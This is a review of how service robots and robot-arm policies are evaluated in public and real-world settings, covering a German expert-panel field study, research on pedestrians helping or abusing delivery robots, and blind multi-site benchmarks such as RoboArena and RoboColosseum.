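The approach follows an earlier European manufacturing contest in which competitors proposed their own goals and measures, subject to peer review. In the first phase of the German study, the people deploying each robot proposed how to measure it, and a panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and economists revised the proposals at a workshop in December 2023. The panel spent a day with each robot in a laboratory or closed-off area in the second phase, and a day with each in a place open to the public in the third. The workshop and the six visits make up the study's seven events.

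Fifteen people served on the panel over the three years, with four to seven present at each event. Some came from the projects deploying the robots, so they knew the machines well but also had a stake in the results.

The panel used four categories. Task fulfilment is how well the robot does its job. Interaction quality is whether people understand the robot and feel comfortable near it. Safety concerns harm to people. Economic viability is whether someone could afford to keep the robot running. The projects addressed this last category by writing business plans rather than measuring costs.

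### What changed when the public arrived

Memmesheimer and colleagues report these results for task fulfilment:

| Robot and measure | Controlled setting | Public setting |
|---|---|---|
| Litter robot: items collected | Seven items missed in each of two runs | 16 of 23 on grass, 15 of 15 on gravel |
| Sweeping robot: dirt removed | 19 of 20 items | Paper and broken glass removed, coffee spread around |
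| Sweeping robot: area covered per minute | 13.5 m² | 14.5 m² |
| Library robot: dialogue score | 35.7% | 43.2% |

To test the litter robot, panel members scattered a counted set of cigarette ends and bottle caps so they could tell how many it missed. On an artificial lawn, it mostly missed unfamiliar objects such as rubber bands and cable ties. On the grass in Munich, most misses occurred because the robot steered around people and never reached the litter near them. Some bottle caps had also sunk into the ground. On gravel, with nobody deliberately disturbing it, the robot collected everything. Both the surface and the level of disturbance differed between the grass and gravel runs, so it is unclear how much each affected the result. The lower score on grass also partly reflects good interaction, because the robot is supposed to keep away from people.

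The project's internal report lists 219 items for the same run on grass, including litter that was already in the park and rotten leaves that the software mistook for cigarette ends. The total gives some idea of the robot's workload, but only the counted litter shows how much the robot missed.

The sweeping robot covered slightly more ground per minute in the open underpass than in the closed-off area, but it spread the coffee instead of cleaning it up. A station manager who looked only at the area covered would wrongly conclude that the robot cleaned better in the open underpass.

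Pepper's score combines ratings of its greeting (10%), book recommendation (60%), farewell (10%) and technical functions (20%). In Duisburg, Pepper repeatedly misunderstood a visitor who wanted a particular book, got stuck processing, and gave information about the book but not where to find it in the library. It still scored 7.5 points higher than in the laboratory. With only one conversation in each setting, the increase could easily be due to chance or to what the visitor happened to ask.

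The public had little part in rating interaction quality. In Munich most passers-by kept their distance, and in Ulm the markings around the robot's work area kept many people away. Only panel members completed the questionnaires, and in Ulm they also provoked the robot to see how it would react. Experts can spot a confusing signal light, but they already know what the robot is for and that it will probably stop for them.

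### Children, hiking poles and barbecues

Industrial safety standards generally assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. Memmesheimer and colleagues therefore tested a litter robot for the park with objects made to represent a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected the objects in most cases but missed the grill leg in one test. A robot that knocks over a lit grill could scatter embers and injure people without touching them.

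The robot's bumper is its certified protection against collisions. The safety experts tested it by driving the robot at its autonomous speed of 0.3 metres per second into devices that measure impact force. Under remote control the robot moved faster, and its impact force exceeded the acceptable limit. Switching to a human operator, which many tests treat as the fallback when autonomy fails, therefore made a collision more dangerous in this case.

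The panel did not repeat the safety tests in public because it reasoned that the robots had not changed. But Memmesheimer and colleagues also describe the robots as continuously developed, and acknowledge that they did not record the software versions. Even with identical software, a running child is harder to detect and avoid than a cloth-covered cylinder. The study also excluded protection of the robots against interference or damage.

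### A shared procedure and no ranking

Memmesheimer and colleagues argue that contests are too structured for robots that are nearly ready for use. To compare teams fairly, organisers fix the task and make the setting reproducible. A robot can win under these conditions even if it alarms passers-by or is too expensive for any city.

Contests differ less from the German tests than this argument implies. Earth Rovers drive on ordinary pavements, and the restaurant task at RoboCup@Home may include real customers. The German tests also had plenty of structure, including counted litter, marked work areas and single-day visits, and long-term trials were beyond the study's scope. The argument about breadth is more convincing, since few contests consider the cost of running a robot.

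The study's main conclusion is that testers can reuse the procedure for different robot uses even when the measures have to change. Testers would choose measures in the same four categories, justify each one and document every change. Good results elsewhere could not make up for poor safety. The panel had also tried a common checklist for interaction quality, drawn partly from principles for judging software, such as "help and documentation", but could not apply several of its categories to a sweeping robot that people only walk past.

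The drawback of this conclusion is that it gives up ranking robots. A city choosing between two litter robots needs a common measure, even if there is no need to compare a litter robot with a library robot. If one maker reports the share of items collected and the other the area cleaned per hour, the city can't tell which robot to buy. Makers who propose their own measures may also choose flattering ones, although a critical panel can limit this. Memmesheimer and colleagues would still allow direct comparisons between sufficiently similar cases. The city could follow their procedure to decide what matters in its parks, then run a small contest between the bidders on those measures.

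### People with other things to do

Most people who meet a robot in the street are on their way somewhere or busy working. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship's knee-high delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. They recorded about 12 hours of video over three days and made further observations in Tallinn, Estonia.

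Obstruction was often accidental. On collection day, wheelie bins repeatedly stopped a robot, for 30 seconds to more than a minute at a time. Scaffolding stopped another for a minute. The robots also got in people's way. One braked abruptly for no visible reason, and the pedestrian behind it almost tripped. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) adds that delivery robots can become obstacles on walkways, where they face some of the same difficulties as people with mobility disabilities.

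Pelikan and colleagues found that people constantly made small adjustments to let the robots through. Two pedestrians walking side by side moved into single file. A restaurant worker pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. The researchers call this "accommodation work" and consider it perhaps more important to the robots' success than the conspicuous cases of help and abuse. They selected clips to illustrate how such encounters unfold, so the study does not show how often they happen. The researchers also walked behind the robots with cameras, which may have made some people more considerate.

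Many people ignore robots. In a public trial reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), 388 people ignored a small humanoid called Nao that offered them free gifts, whereas only 17 ignored a human.

### Curiosity and hostility

People who obstruct or hit a robot may be trying to see how it reacts or trying to harm it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić and colleagues, 2015) dealt with children who obstructed a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. A separate study, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, describes children in a shopping centre who insulted a robot, repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot, and most said they did it for enjoyment or because they were curious about its reactions. Because the researchers sought out these children, the interviews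 help to explain the behaviour but don't show how common it was.

Adults also experiment with robots. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), on robotic rubbish bins, describes people who covered a robot's camera to see how it would respond. Avride, which makes delivery robots for Uber Eats, told Fox News that when its robots enter a new area, people may step in front of one to test it. These people are informally doing what an adversarial tester does, but they don't record what they changed or how the robot reacted.

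A kick can also be hard to classify. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who stopped work to make room for a robot. When the robot slowed down, he told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick. In context, the kick seems to have been an impatient sort of help, though an observer who recorded only the kick would call it abuse. Fox News reported that in March 2026 people in Philadelphia kicked an Uber Eats robot until it fell over, then set it back on its wheels. A complete record of that run would include both an attack and an intervention.

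*Robot Vandalism* (2026) argues that people sometimes damage robots as a political act, in conflicts over who controls public space. It examines three cases: the burning of Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles in 2025, vandalism of a security robot in San Francisco in 2017, and the destruction of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia in 2015. Three cases chosen for this argument can't establish how much vandalism is political. They still matter for a threat model, because a protester who wants to destroy a robot behaves differently from a child who wants a reaction and may lose interest without one.

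Making robots more likeable may do little to prevent abuse. Lindsay Ouellette, who studied robot abuse for her doctorate at Temple University, told the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn (2026) that giving robots human features did not protect them. In the gift trial, several people stole from Nao or handled it aggressively. The robot asked them to stop, with mixed results, and the researchers suspected that this might even have encouraged some of them.

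### How often people damage robots

Most of the available numbers come from companies. Kiwibot's chief executive, cited in Wilkins's *Bot Bashing*, said that people vandalised the company's delivery robots during about 1,600 of their first 80,000 completed deliveries at the University of California, Berkeley, or 2%. Serve Robotics, another delivery company, reported 11 incomplete deliveries in a recent set of 10,000, so vandals could have prevented at most 0.11% of them.

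The nearly twentyfold drop between these figures is not a reliable measure of how much people's behavior changed, because the companies counted different things. Kiwibot counted incidents during deliveries that its robots finished, while Serve counted those its robots did not finish. If someone kicks over a robot and a stranger sets it upright, the delivery may appear in Kiwibot's count but not in Serve's. The robots also worked in different places, and both companies had an interest in how the public saw the problem.

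Police records would miss many incidents. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that the company pays for repairs but doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous. News reports don't provide a full count either, because they cover only some cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, reported that someone kicked over an Uber Eats robot 18 days after it arrived in Philadelphia.

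City complaint lines may eventually provide a more public record. Chicago, which has about 100 delivery robots, created a category for them on its 311 line for non-emergency requests, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Residents would probably use it more to report robots that block or hit people than to report people who attack robots. Complaints would also have to be compared with the number of trips, because fifty complaints in a month is a much higher rate for robots that made 500 trips than for robots that made 50,000.

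### Help that no log records

Strangers also help robots, sometimes without being asked. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) summarises field observations of people who cleared snow in front of delivery robots, pushed them free or removed obstacles. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a passer-by who stopped to press a pedestrian crossing button for a robot that could not press it.

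All of these acts are interventions. *Walking with Robots* (2026) points out that delivery robots still have a reputation for being fully autonomous and needing no help from people nearby. If a company counts only interventions by its own staff, help from strangers will make its robots seem more autonomous than they are.

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries, with help from an operator on 5 and from strangers on another 15. The company's log would show 95 deliveries without help, but the true number is 80. If the robot then moved to a city where strangers helped on only 5 deliveries and an operator had to help on 15, the log would show 85, although the robot would be no less capable. RoboCup@Home deducts points when a robot relies on people in this way, but nobody records the help a robot gets from strangers on a pavement.

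*Peek into the \`White-Box'* (2025) provides a rare count of how often people help a robot. In 15.5 hours of fieldwork, 29 passers-by stepped in to resolve the robot's uncertainties, nearly two an hour. The researchers ran the robot to study how bystanders respond to its uncertainty, so the rate may be quite different for a robot stuck on an ordinary delivery. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* summarises another study, in which people in a US city sometimes helped stuck robots and sometimes ignored them. Such help also raises a question of fairness, because passers-by do unpaid work for a delivery company.

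The person who helps a driverless taxi may be a police officer. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites a 2025 news report about officers in Austin, Texas, who moved Waymo cars that had pulled over in severe weather and were blocking traffic. Stopping may have been the software's safest option, but it left the police to clear the road. A count of collisions would not capture this dependence on human help.

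### Hidden operators

In many field studies, a researcher secretly steers the robot while the public believes it acts by itself. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. The rubbish-bin robots whose cameras people covered had a hidden operator. The method helps researchers learn how people will treat a robot before anyone has written software that could handle the situation, but it provides no evidence of what the robot could do alone.

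The operator can also influence how people behave. With the rubbish-bin robots, the operator sometimes failed to recognise what people wanted, but people still read meaning into the robot's next movement. An operator who sees a child about to block the robot can steer around the child or wait, whereas a program might keep inching forwards and make blocking it more fun. The amount of obstruction seen in such a study may therefore change once software controls the robot.

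*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) contrasts robots that researchers control with commercial robots that they do not. Researchers who run their own robot know when someone is steering it. With a commercial robot, the company may know, but people watching from the pavement usually do not. Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the staff who monitor Starship's robots remotely. When a robot in their videos waits at scaffolding and then moves off, its software may have found a way through or an operator may have taken over. To find out, researchers would need the company's timestamped record of operator commands to compare with their own video.

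## Blind comparisons of robot policies at many sites: RoboArena, RoboChallenge and RoboColosseum

The German panel that tested litter-picking, sweeping and library robots gave up ranking them because their jobs had too little in common. Policies for robot arms are easier to rank because several can take turns controlling the same arm. Testing them all at the same laboratory table makes their scores comparable, but the results may not hold in home kitchens. If testers instead try each policy in different kitchens, one may rank first only because its kitchens were tidier.

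RoboChallenge (October 2025) tests every policy on the same robots in closely matched scenes. RoboArena (June 2025) and RoboColosseum (November 2026) let the scene change from one comparison to the next, but in each scene an evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which.

### How much the tester matters

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank of ten robots of four types that research teams can use over the internet. A team downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, trains its policy and requests a test. During the test, the team's computer receives the camera images and sends back movement commands. The benchmark has 30 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls, watering a plant and plugging in network cables, each run ten times.

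In the developers' experience, a policy's success rate on a task could swing from 0% to 100% between tests with the same objects. They compared three groups of testers on two tasks to see how much of this came from the person setting out the objects. The first group had recorded the demonstrations and tried to place the objects in the same range of positions. The second group were newcomers who had only read the instruction. The third group had built the policies and tried to get the best results they could.

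The policies' builders got higher success rates. They learned from earlier runs and moved the objects towards positions where the robot tended to succeed, which Yakefu and colleagues call "sweet spots", although the placements still looked random. The newcomers got unstable results because they didn't know how widely to vary the positions and sometimes chose a good or bad one by accident.

RoboChallenge standardizes the objects' starting positions by laying a photograph from a held-back demonstration over the live camera picture. The tester moves the objects until the two images match. Yakefu and colleagues found that this gave steadier results than relying on experienced testers. Because the starting positions are fixed, teams could tune their policies to them, although the developers had not seen this happen.

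The developers left lighting and small camera shifts uncontrolled because they thought a policy should cope with both. When they altered or partly covered a camera image from a typical run, the policies' planned movements barely changed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they did not test whether a robot would still complete the task. In REAL-I, the winning team's policy performed clearly worse in a new hall until the team retrained it.

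### What RoboChallenge found

The best entry was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that the developers had trained separately for each task. Its average success rate was 43.7% in the detailed results and 42.67% in the summary ranking, a difference of three runs in 300. When college volunteers trained the same model on many tasks at once, with about 50 demonstrations from each, it succeeded in about 18% of runs.

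The averages don't show how much results differed between tasks. The best entry succeeded in all ten runs at stacking bowls, stacking blocks and turning on a tap, but failed every run on seven other tasks. On one of these, sorting books, it still earned 60 of 100 progress points. Across all five entries, the average success rate was 42% for simple picking and placing, 8% for soft materials such as towels, and 5% for tasks in which the same view can occur at different stages. In that last group, a policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish, for example, an arm moving toward a shelf from one moving back.

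Because the policies run on the teams' own computers, Yakefu and colleagues cannot confirm which model a team is using, or even that no person is steering the robot. The Earth Rover Challenge has the same limitation. Yakefu and colleagues also propose a blind procedure for comparing policies, in which a tester prepares the scene and the system then picks an unnamed policy at random. They had not yet offered it to users, but RoboArena already used a similar idea.

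### Two unnamed policies in one scene

The developers of RoboArena gave up standard tasks altogether. In the version that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, tested, evaluators at seven institutions used the same model of arm, a Franka on a wheeled table. A comparison goes as follows:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random.
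2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as putting a cup in a bowl.
3. Policy A attempts the task, the evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and policy B attempts it.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

This is a blind paired comparison, and it is fair even if nobody ever recreates the scene. Evaluators see only the policies' network addresses, not their names, so although they may place a cup badly for the second run, they don't know which policy it will hurt. The builders in RoboChallenge's experiment, by contrast, could exploit sweet spots because they knew whose policy they were testing.

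Asking evaluators which policy they prefer captures differences that a progress score misses. In one comparison, both policies completed a task with a computer mouse, but one dropped the mouse too early and had to pick it up again. The evaluator preferred the other policy. Atreya and colleagues found that preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, including cases where the scores were equal. Preferences partly reflect taste, since one evaluator may value speed and another caution.

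The evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies, two at a time. As a check, they also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and Atreya and colleagues ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with this exhaustive ranking better than did the ranking from a conventional test, which had 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

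This is strong evidence that running two of the seven policies in each scene gives much the same ranking as running all seven. It is weaker evidence that RoboArena is more accurate than a conventional test, because the exhaustive ranking came from RoboArena's own tasks and scenes, which put a conventional test with different tasks at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would need a third set of tasks that neither method had used.

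Evaluators also change many things at once between scenes, so it is hard to tell from the comparisons whether a policy failed because of the light, the camera angle or the object. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests to identify the cause.

### When the evaluators are also competitors

RoboArena has grown since the first study. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a third-party catalogue entry, lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs by 17 July 2026. A month earlier, Pertsch, one of the project's leaders, announced that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation, partly thanks to reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, 2026, a repost of his announcement).

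Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not tested how well RoboArena would withstand dishonest evaluators. Teams evaluate other people's policies to earn credits for testing their own, so many evaluators are also competitors. A researcher who has watched a policy for months may recognise it by how it moves, even when its name is hidden. Teams also host their own policies, which creates the same identity problem as in RoboChallenge. Hiding names is therefore only a partial safeguard, though none of this shows that anyone has manipulated the results.

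### RoboColosseum: 124 sites and two tracks

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, ran blind comparisons on a much larger scale from 17 September to 28 October 2026. The sites included offices, libraries, homes, parks, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The similarly named *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project that tests policies mainly in simulation.

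The project used four robots: the low-cost SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, the two-armed YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid. It tested eight AI models. Five were VLAs, and three were general-purpose AI agents built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The tests had two tracks:

| | Open track | Fine-tune track |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the particular task | None | 100 demonstrations per task |
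| Tasks | 5,699, chosen by evaluators | 20, five per robot |
| Models | Five VLAs and three agents | Five VLAs |
| Runs | Two models, one run each per task | 25 per model and task |
| Main results | Rating based on success and task difficulty | Success rate and progress score |

Even in the open track, the VLAs had trained on large datasets recorded with the same type of robot, though not on demonstrations of the task they were about to attempt.

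There are many robot benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep changing, partly because of cost, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* in the newsletter itcanthink. Instead of relying on students and volunteers, RoboColosseum hired up to 30 full-time operators, who can test every day and follow a common procedure. However, the evaluators all worked for one project, so the 124 sites did not provide 124 independent judgements.

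### Ability minus difficulty

A raw success rate would be unfair in the open track. One policy might pick up sponges while another has to thread a needle. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who developed it for intelligence and attainment tests. It gives each policy an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, β, on the same scale. The chance of success is

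P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

The leaderboard converts ability into a rating that resembles a chess rating:

R = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ.

Since 400 / ln 10 is about 174, one unit of ability is worth about 174 rating points.

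Suppose policy P has an ability of 0 and a rating of 1500, while policy Q has an ability of 1 and a rating of 1674. On a task of difficulty 0, P succeeds half the time and Q 73% of the time. On a task of difficulty 4, P succeeds about 2% of the time and Q about 5%. Q is 174 points ahead in both cases, but it is too unreliable to run unsupervised on the harder task. A leaderboard of ratings can therefore rank policies without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

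The model also shows why the project needed so many comparisons. The comparisons that best separate the policies are those in which only one succeeds, and that one will be Q 73% of the time, regardless of the task's difficulty. If both succeed or both fail, the task was probably easy or hard, respectively, but there is little evidence about which policy is better. For two policies that each succeed on 10% of tasks, independently of each other, about 81 comparisons in 100 would end in two failures and only 18 in a single success.

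### How well the model fits robots

Each open task had only two runs, which is very little evidence of its difficulty, so Nguyen and colleagues had evaluators rate the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10. The model assumes that higher-rated tasks are harder on average, then adjusts its estimate for each task based on the run results.

These difficulty ratings may not be independent of the results. Evaluators recorded them alongside their verdict on the two runs, and someone who has just watched two robots fail to pick up a spoon may rate the task as harder because of it. Having evaluators rate each task before the robots start would avoid this problem.

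The Rasch model also simplifies heavily by giving each policy a single ability number, which implies that a policy with higher ability has a better chance on every task. Results from the fine-tune track contradict this. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 runs but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88% of runs. The pattern may be less extreme in the open track, because each policy in the fine-tune track had trained separately for each task.

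RoboArena's model handles this better in principle, because it sorts comparisons into hidden types of task and lets a policy be stronger on some types than on others. But it has to estimate more quantities with less information, since it uses evaluators' preferences without difficulty ratings.

### Choosing which policies to compare

If policy P has beaten policy Q in 90 of 100 comparisons, another comparison between them is of little use. Active matchmaking gives priority to pairs whose relative standing is still uncertain. After an initial round, RoboColosseum selects each pair with a probability proportional to

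s/√n − s/√(n + 1),

where n is the number of comparisons the pair has had and s is a measure of how much its results vary. The expression estimates how much one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty. If s is the same for two pairs, one with 10 previous comparisons is about 30 times as likely to come up as one with 100.

Nguyen and colleagues compared active matchmaking with choosing all pairs equally often. They measured the share of model pairs that each method put in the same order as the ranking from all the data. Active matchmaking reached about 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas equal sampling needed about 1,000. Each comparison takes two runs on a real robot, so active matchmaking needs around 1,000 fewer runs.

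Eight models form 28 pairs, so 90% agreement leaves about three pairs in the wrong order. In a separate analysis using random samples of the data, average agreement did not reach 95% until the samples contained about 4,755 comparisons. That was 83% of the full dataset, and a sample that large will naturally resemble the whole.

A more independent check split the sites into two groups and ranked the models separately in each. For the Franka and YAM robots, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs in the same order. For the SO-101, they agreed on only 59% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. The SO-101 ranking therefore depends heavily on which sites are included.

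Matchmaking pairs policies where the ranking is uncertain, but the evaluator still chooses the task. The pairing is not designed to find conditions in which a policy fails.

### General-purpose agents against specialised policies

The three AI agents were not trained on robot demonstrations for these tests. At each step, an agent received the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It then chose a new position for the arm and waited for the movement to finish before the next step. An agent could take at most 30 steps in a run.

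They nevertheless competed well with the specialised VLAs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the SO-101 and the YAM. Across 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Opus made 12.1 percentage points more progress than its VLA opponents and Astra made 11.0 points more, but Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. The results for Opus and Astra are consistent with *RobotAgentBench*, where an agent controlling a robot through code scored higher on manipulation than any VLA working alone.

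The blinding was probably weaker in these comparisons. An agent has to contact its provider's computers before each movement, so it acts much more slowly than a VLA, and an evaluator could easily guess from the pauses which kind of model was running. This would matter more for a subjective preference than it does for the ratings, which depend on whether the robot completed the task.

In their standard instructions, the agents are also told that a human supervisor may send feedback during a run and that they should treat it as trusted guidance. Any such message would be an intervention. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many were sent, so readers cannot tell whether the agents always worked alone.

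### High ranks and low success rates

No model succeeded in more than 13% of its runs in any of the six categories of open task, which ranged from picking up objects to handling cloth and using tools. MolmoAct2 had the best estimated comparison score of the five VLAs in every category, at 58% to 77%, where 50% is average, but it succeeded in only 6% to 13% of its runs, depending on the category.

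Success also depended heavily on how hard the evaluators thought the task was:

| Difficulty rating | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 30.7% | 56.6% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Robots succeeded nearly one time in three on tasks that people considered fairly easy, but only one time in 250 on the hardest, where they generally made almost no progress. Part of the decline may come from evaluators rating tasks as harder after seeing robots fail, and the mix of robots also differed between difficulty levels. These effects would have to be very large to explain such a drop.

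Another reason for some caution about MolmoAct2's lead is that several of its developers also worked on RoboColosseum. The open-track versions of all the VLAs for the SO-101 and the YAM were trained on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project, and the YAM robot's setup was copied from that project. Blinding prevents evaluators from favouring a model by name, but it cannot remove an advantage from familiar data and hardware. There is no direct evidence of how large that advantage was.

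NVIDIA reports that policies rank in its RoboLab benchmark much as they do in RoboArena. That could help developers choose between policies with fewer tests on real robots, but it does not solve the problem of low success rates. Two benchmarks can rank policies in the same order even if the top policy succeeds 80% of the time in one and 10% in the other.

### A hundred demonstrations from the same place

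In the fine-tune track, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, which operators recorded at the test site with the same robot. The test therefore measures how well a policy learns a task at one site, much as REAL-I's final did, and gives little evidence of how it would perform somewhere unfamiliar.

These are the average results over five tasks per robot:

| Policy | SO-101 success | Franka success | YAM success | G1 success | G1 progress |
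|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% | 16% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% | 23% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% | 13% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% | 23% |

The best scores on the three arm-based robots are far above any in the open track. The tasks were different, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the value of the demonstrations, but it suggests that a business with one fixed job would do better to record demonstrations on site than to pick the leader of the open track.

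The model that leads the open track might be the wrong one to train further. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the open track and first after extra training, while G0.5 fell from second to last. On the three robots that allow this comparison, only 4, 3 and 6 of the 10 pairs of models ranked in the same order in both tracks, about as many as expected by chance. The tracks also used different starting versions of each model, so the reversals can't be attributed to the extra training alone.

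The models' rankings also varied from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement across the four robots with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if the models' average ranks are equal. They found W = 0.24, which is no better than chance, since four unrelated rankings would produce an average W of 0.25.

Much of the disagreement comes from the G1 humanoid. Leaving it out and recalculating W from the published progress scores gives 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. The rankings may therefore be somewhat consistent across the arm-based robots, but five models and three rankings are too few to establish this. The robots also had different tasks, which may explain the low agreement as much as the differences between their bodies do.

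### No completed tasks on the humanoid

The five policies made 625 runs on the G1 and never completed a task. The tasks were putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box to a table, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging keys on a hook. Each policy had 100 demonstrations per task, as on the other robots.

Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, but these figures make the results look better than they were. In the plate task, walking forward is one of five steps, so a robot that reached the counter and did nothing else would earn 20%. According to its description, the key-hanging task doesn't require walking, but walking forward and turning around are two of its six scored steps, so a robot could earn a third of the points by copying unnecessary movements from the demonstrations.

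Progress scores are more useful when the steps follow the task closely. In the laptop-closing task on the Franka arm, G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 runs but got it halfway down in only one. MolmoAct2 got the lid almost closed in 24 runs but closed it fully in only seven. Both policies failed most of the time, but a developer would probably look for different faults in each.

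### Safety stops as failures

Operators could stop a run if the robot was about to damage itself or the objects. RoboColosseum counts a stopped run as a failure, and in the fine-tune track the robot also loses any progress it had made. The rule makes sense for a buyer, because a robot that needs someone to stop it has not done the job. But an operator who wanted a policy to score well would have a reason to let a risky run continue.

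Operators cut short two sets of tests on the YAM robot for safety reasons, stopping GR00T N1.7 after nine runs with a microwave and LingBot-VLA v2 after one run with a drawer. Nguyen and colleagues scored all the remaining runs as zero, as if the robot had attempted them and failed.

LingBot's published result for the drawer task is therefore 0% with a standard error of 0, based on one actual run. The Wilson interval for one failure in one attempt includes underlying success rates as high as 79%. The zero is reasonable as a penalty for dangerous behaviour, but it is a poor estimate of how often the policy would have succeeded. GR00T's zero is better supported, since its progress score implies that none of its nine runs earned any points.

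Scoring all failures alike also hides the difference between harmless and dangerous ones. A policy that waits above the drawer until time runs out gets the same score as one that drives its gripper into the cabinet. A separate count of safety stops would help people decide whether anyone can stand near the robot. The count would still depend on the operators, because a nervous operator may stop a run that a more experienced one would let continue.

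### Who chooses the task and who clears up

Evaluators in RoboColosseum's open track had to choose tasks that were feasible with the objects around them. In an office, they might ask the robot to move a pen or close a laptop. The resulting tasks are more varied than a fixed list, but they are not a random sample of the jobs people want done. Evaluators may avoid glass, hot drinks or anything tedious to clean up, although mistakes with these would matter most in a home.

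Evaluators can also be too optimistic about what is feasible, as the 0.4% success rate on the hardest tasks suggests. A site where people prefer ambitious tasks will have a lower success rate than one where they mostly have robots move sponges. This difference does not bias the ranking, because the paired design gives both policies the same task. It does affect the success rates, so a figure such as 13% depends on the tasks that these evaluators happened to choose.

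The operators also reset the scene after every run. They had to put the cup back in the same place for the second policy, and RoboChallenge's experiment with testers shows that small differences in placement can matter a lot. Careful resetting makes the comparison fairer but leaves part of autonomy untested. In the fine-tune track, runs could last at most 150 seconds. When π0.5 left a laptop slightly open, as it did in 8 of 25 runs, someone opened it again for the next attempt.

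## People as a test condition: staged interference during a task

RoboColosseum's operators handled the objects between runs and mostly kept out of the way while a robot worked. In a shared kitchen, though, someone may take a cup while the robot is reaching for it. In the second half of 2026, several research teams built tests around this kind of interference. Most of the tests took place in simulation, where collisions can't injure anyone.

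### Making an interruption repeatable

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a robot can cope when someone moves the cup it is reaching for. A colleague could wander past and move the cup now and then, but every run would be different. A repeatable test has four steps:

1. Choose one event, such as moving the cup to a particular spot.
2. Tie the event to the robot's progress, such as the moment its gripper comes near the cup.
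3. Run the robot from the same starting state with and without the event.
4. Compare the two runs in each pair.

Robots differ in speed, so it is better to time the interference by the robot's progress than by the clock. If a person moved the cup ten seconds into every run, a fast robot might already be holding it while a slow one had barely started. But when progress is the trigger, a robot that never gets near the cup never faces the interference, so a weak robot can look less sensitive to it than it is.

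*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a particularly strict version of this design. The benchmark is entirely simulated and has 8,000 pairs of runs for each policy. In the disturbed run, the simulator repeats the policy's exact actions from the undisturbed run until the event occurs, so the robot has the same history in both. Without this replay, the robot might approach the cup from a worse angle the second time, and the tester could mistake the effect of the angle for the effect of the event.

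In LIBERO-MAX, the simulator causes the interference, with no person in the scene. It moves the target object or its destination, shifts the camera, corrupts the images, changes the lighting or colours, or adds clutter or an obstacle. A target that suddenly moves poses much the same problem for the robot as a cup that someone has pushed aside, except that there is no hand to avoid.

### Counting pairs instead of comparing averages

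Suppose two robots each complete 20 pairs of runs. Both succeed in 12 undisturbed runs and 9 disturbed ones, so their success rates fall from 60% to 45%. The pairs could still look very different:

| Outcome of the pair | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both runs | 9 | 3 |
| Succeeds undisturbed, fails disturbed | 3 | 9 |
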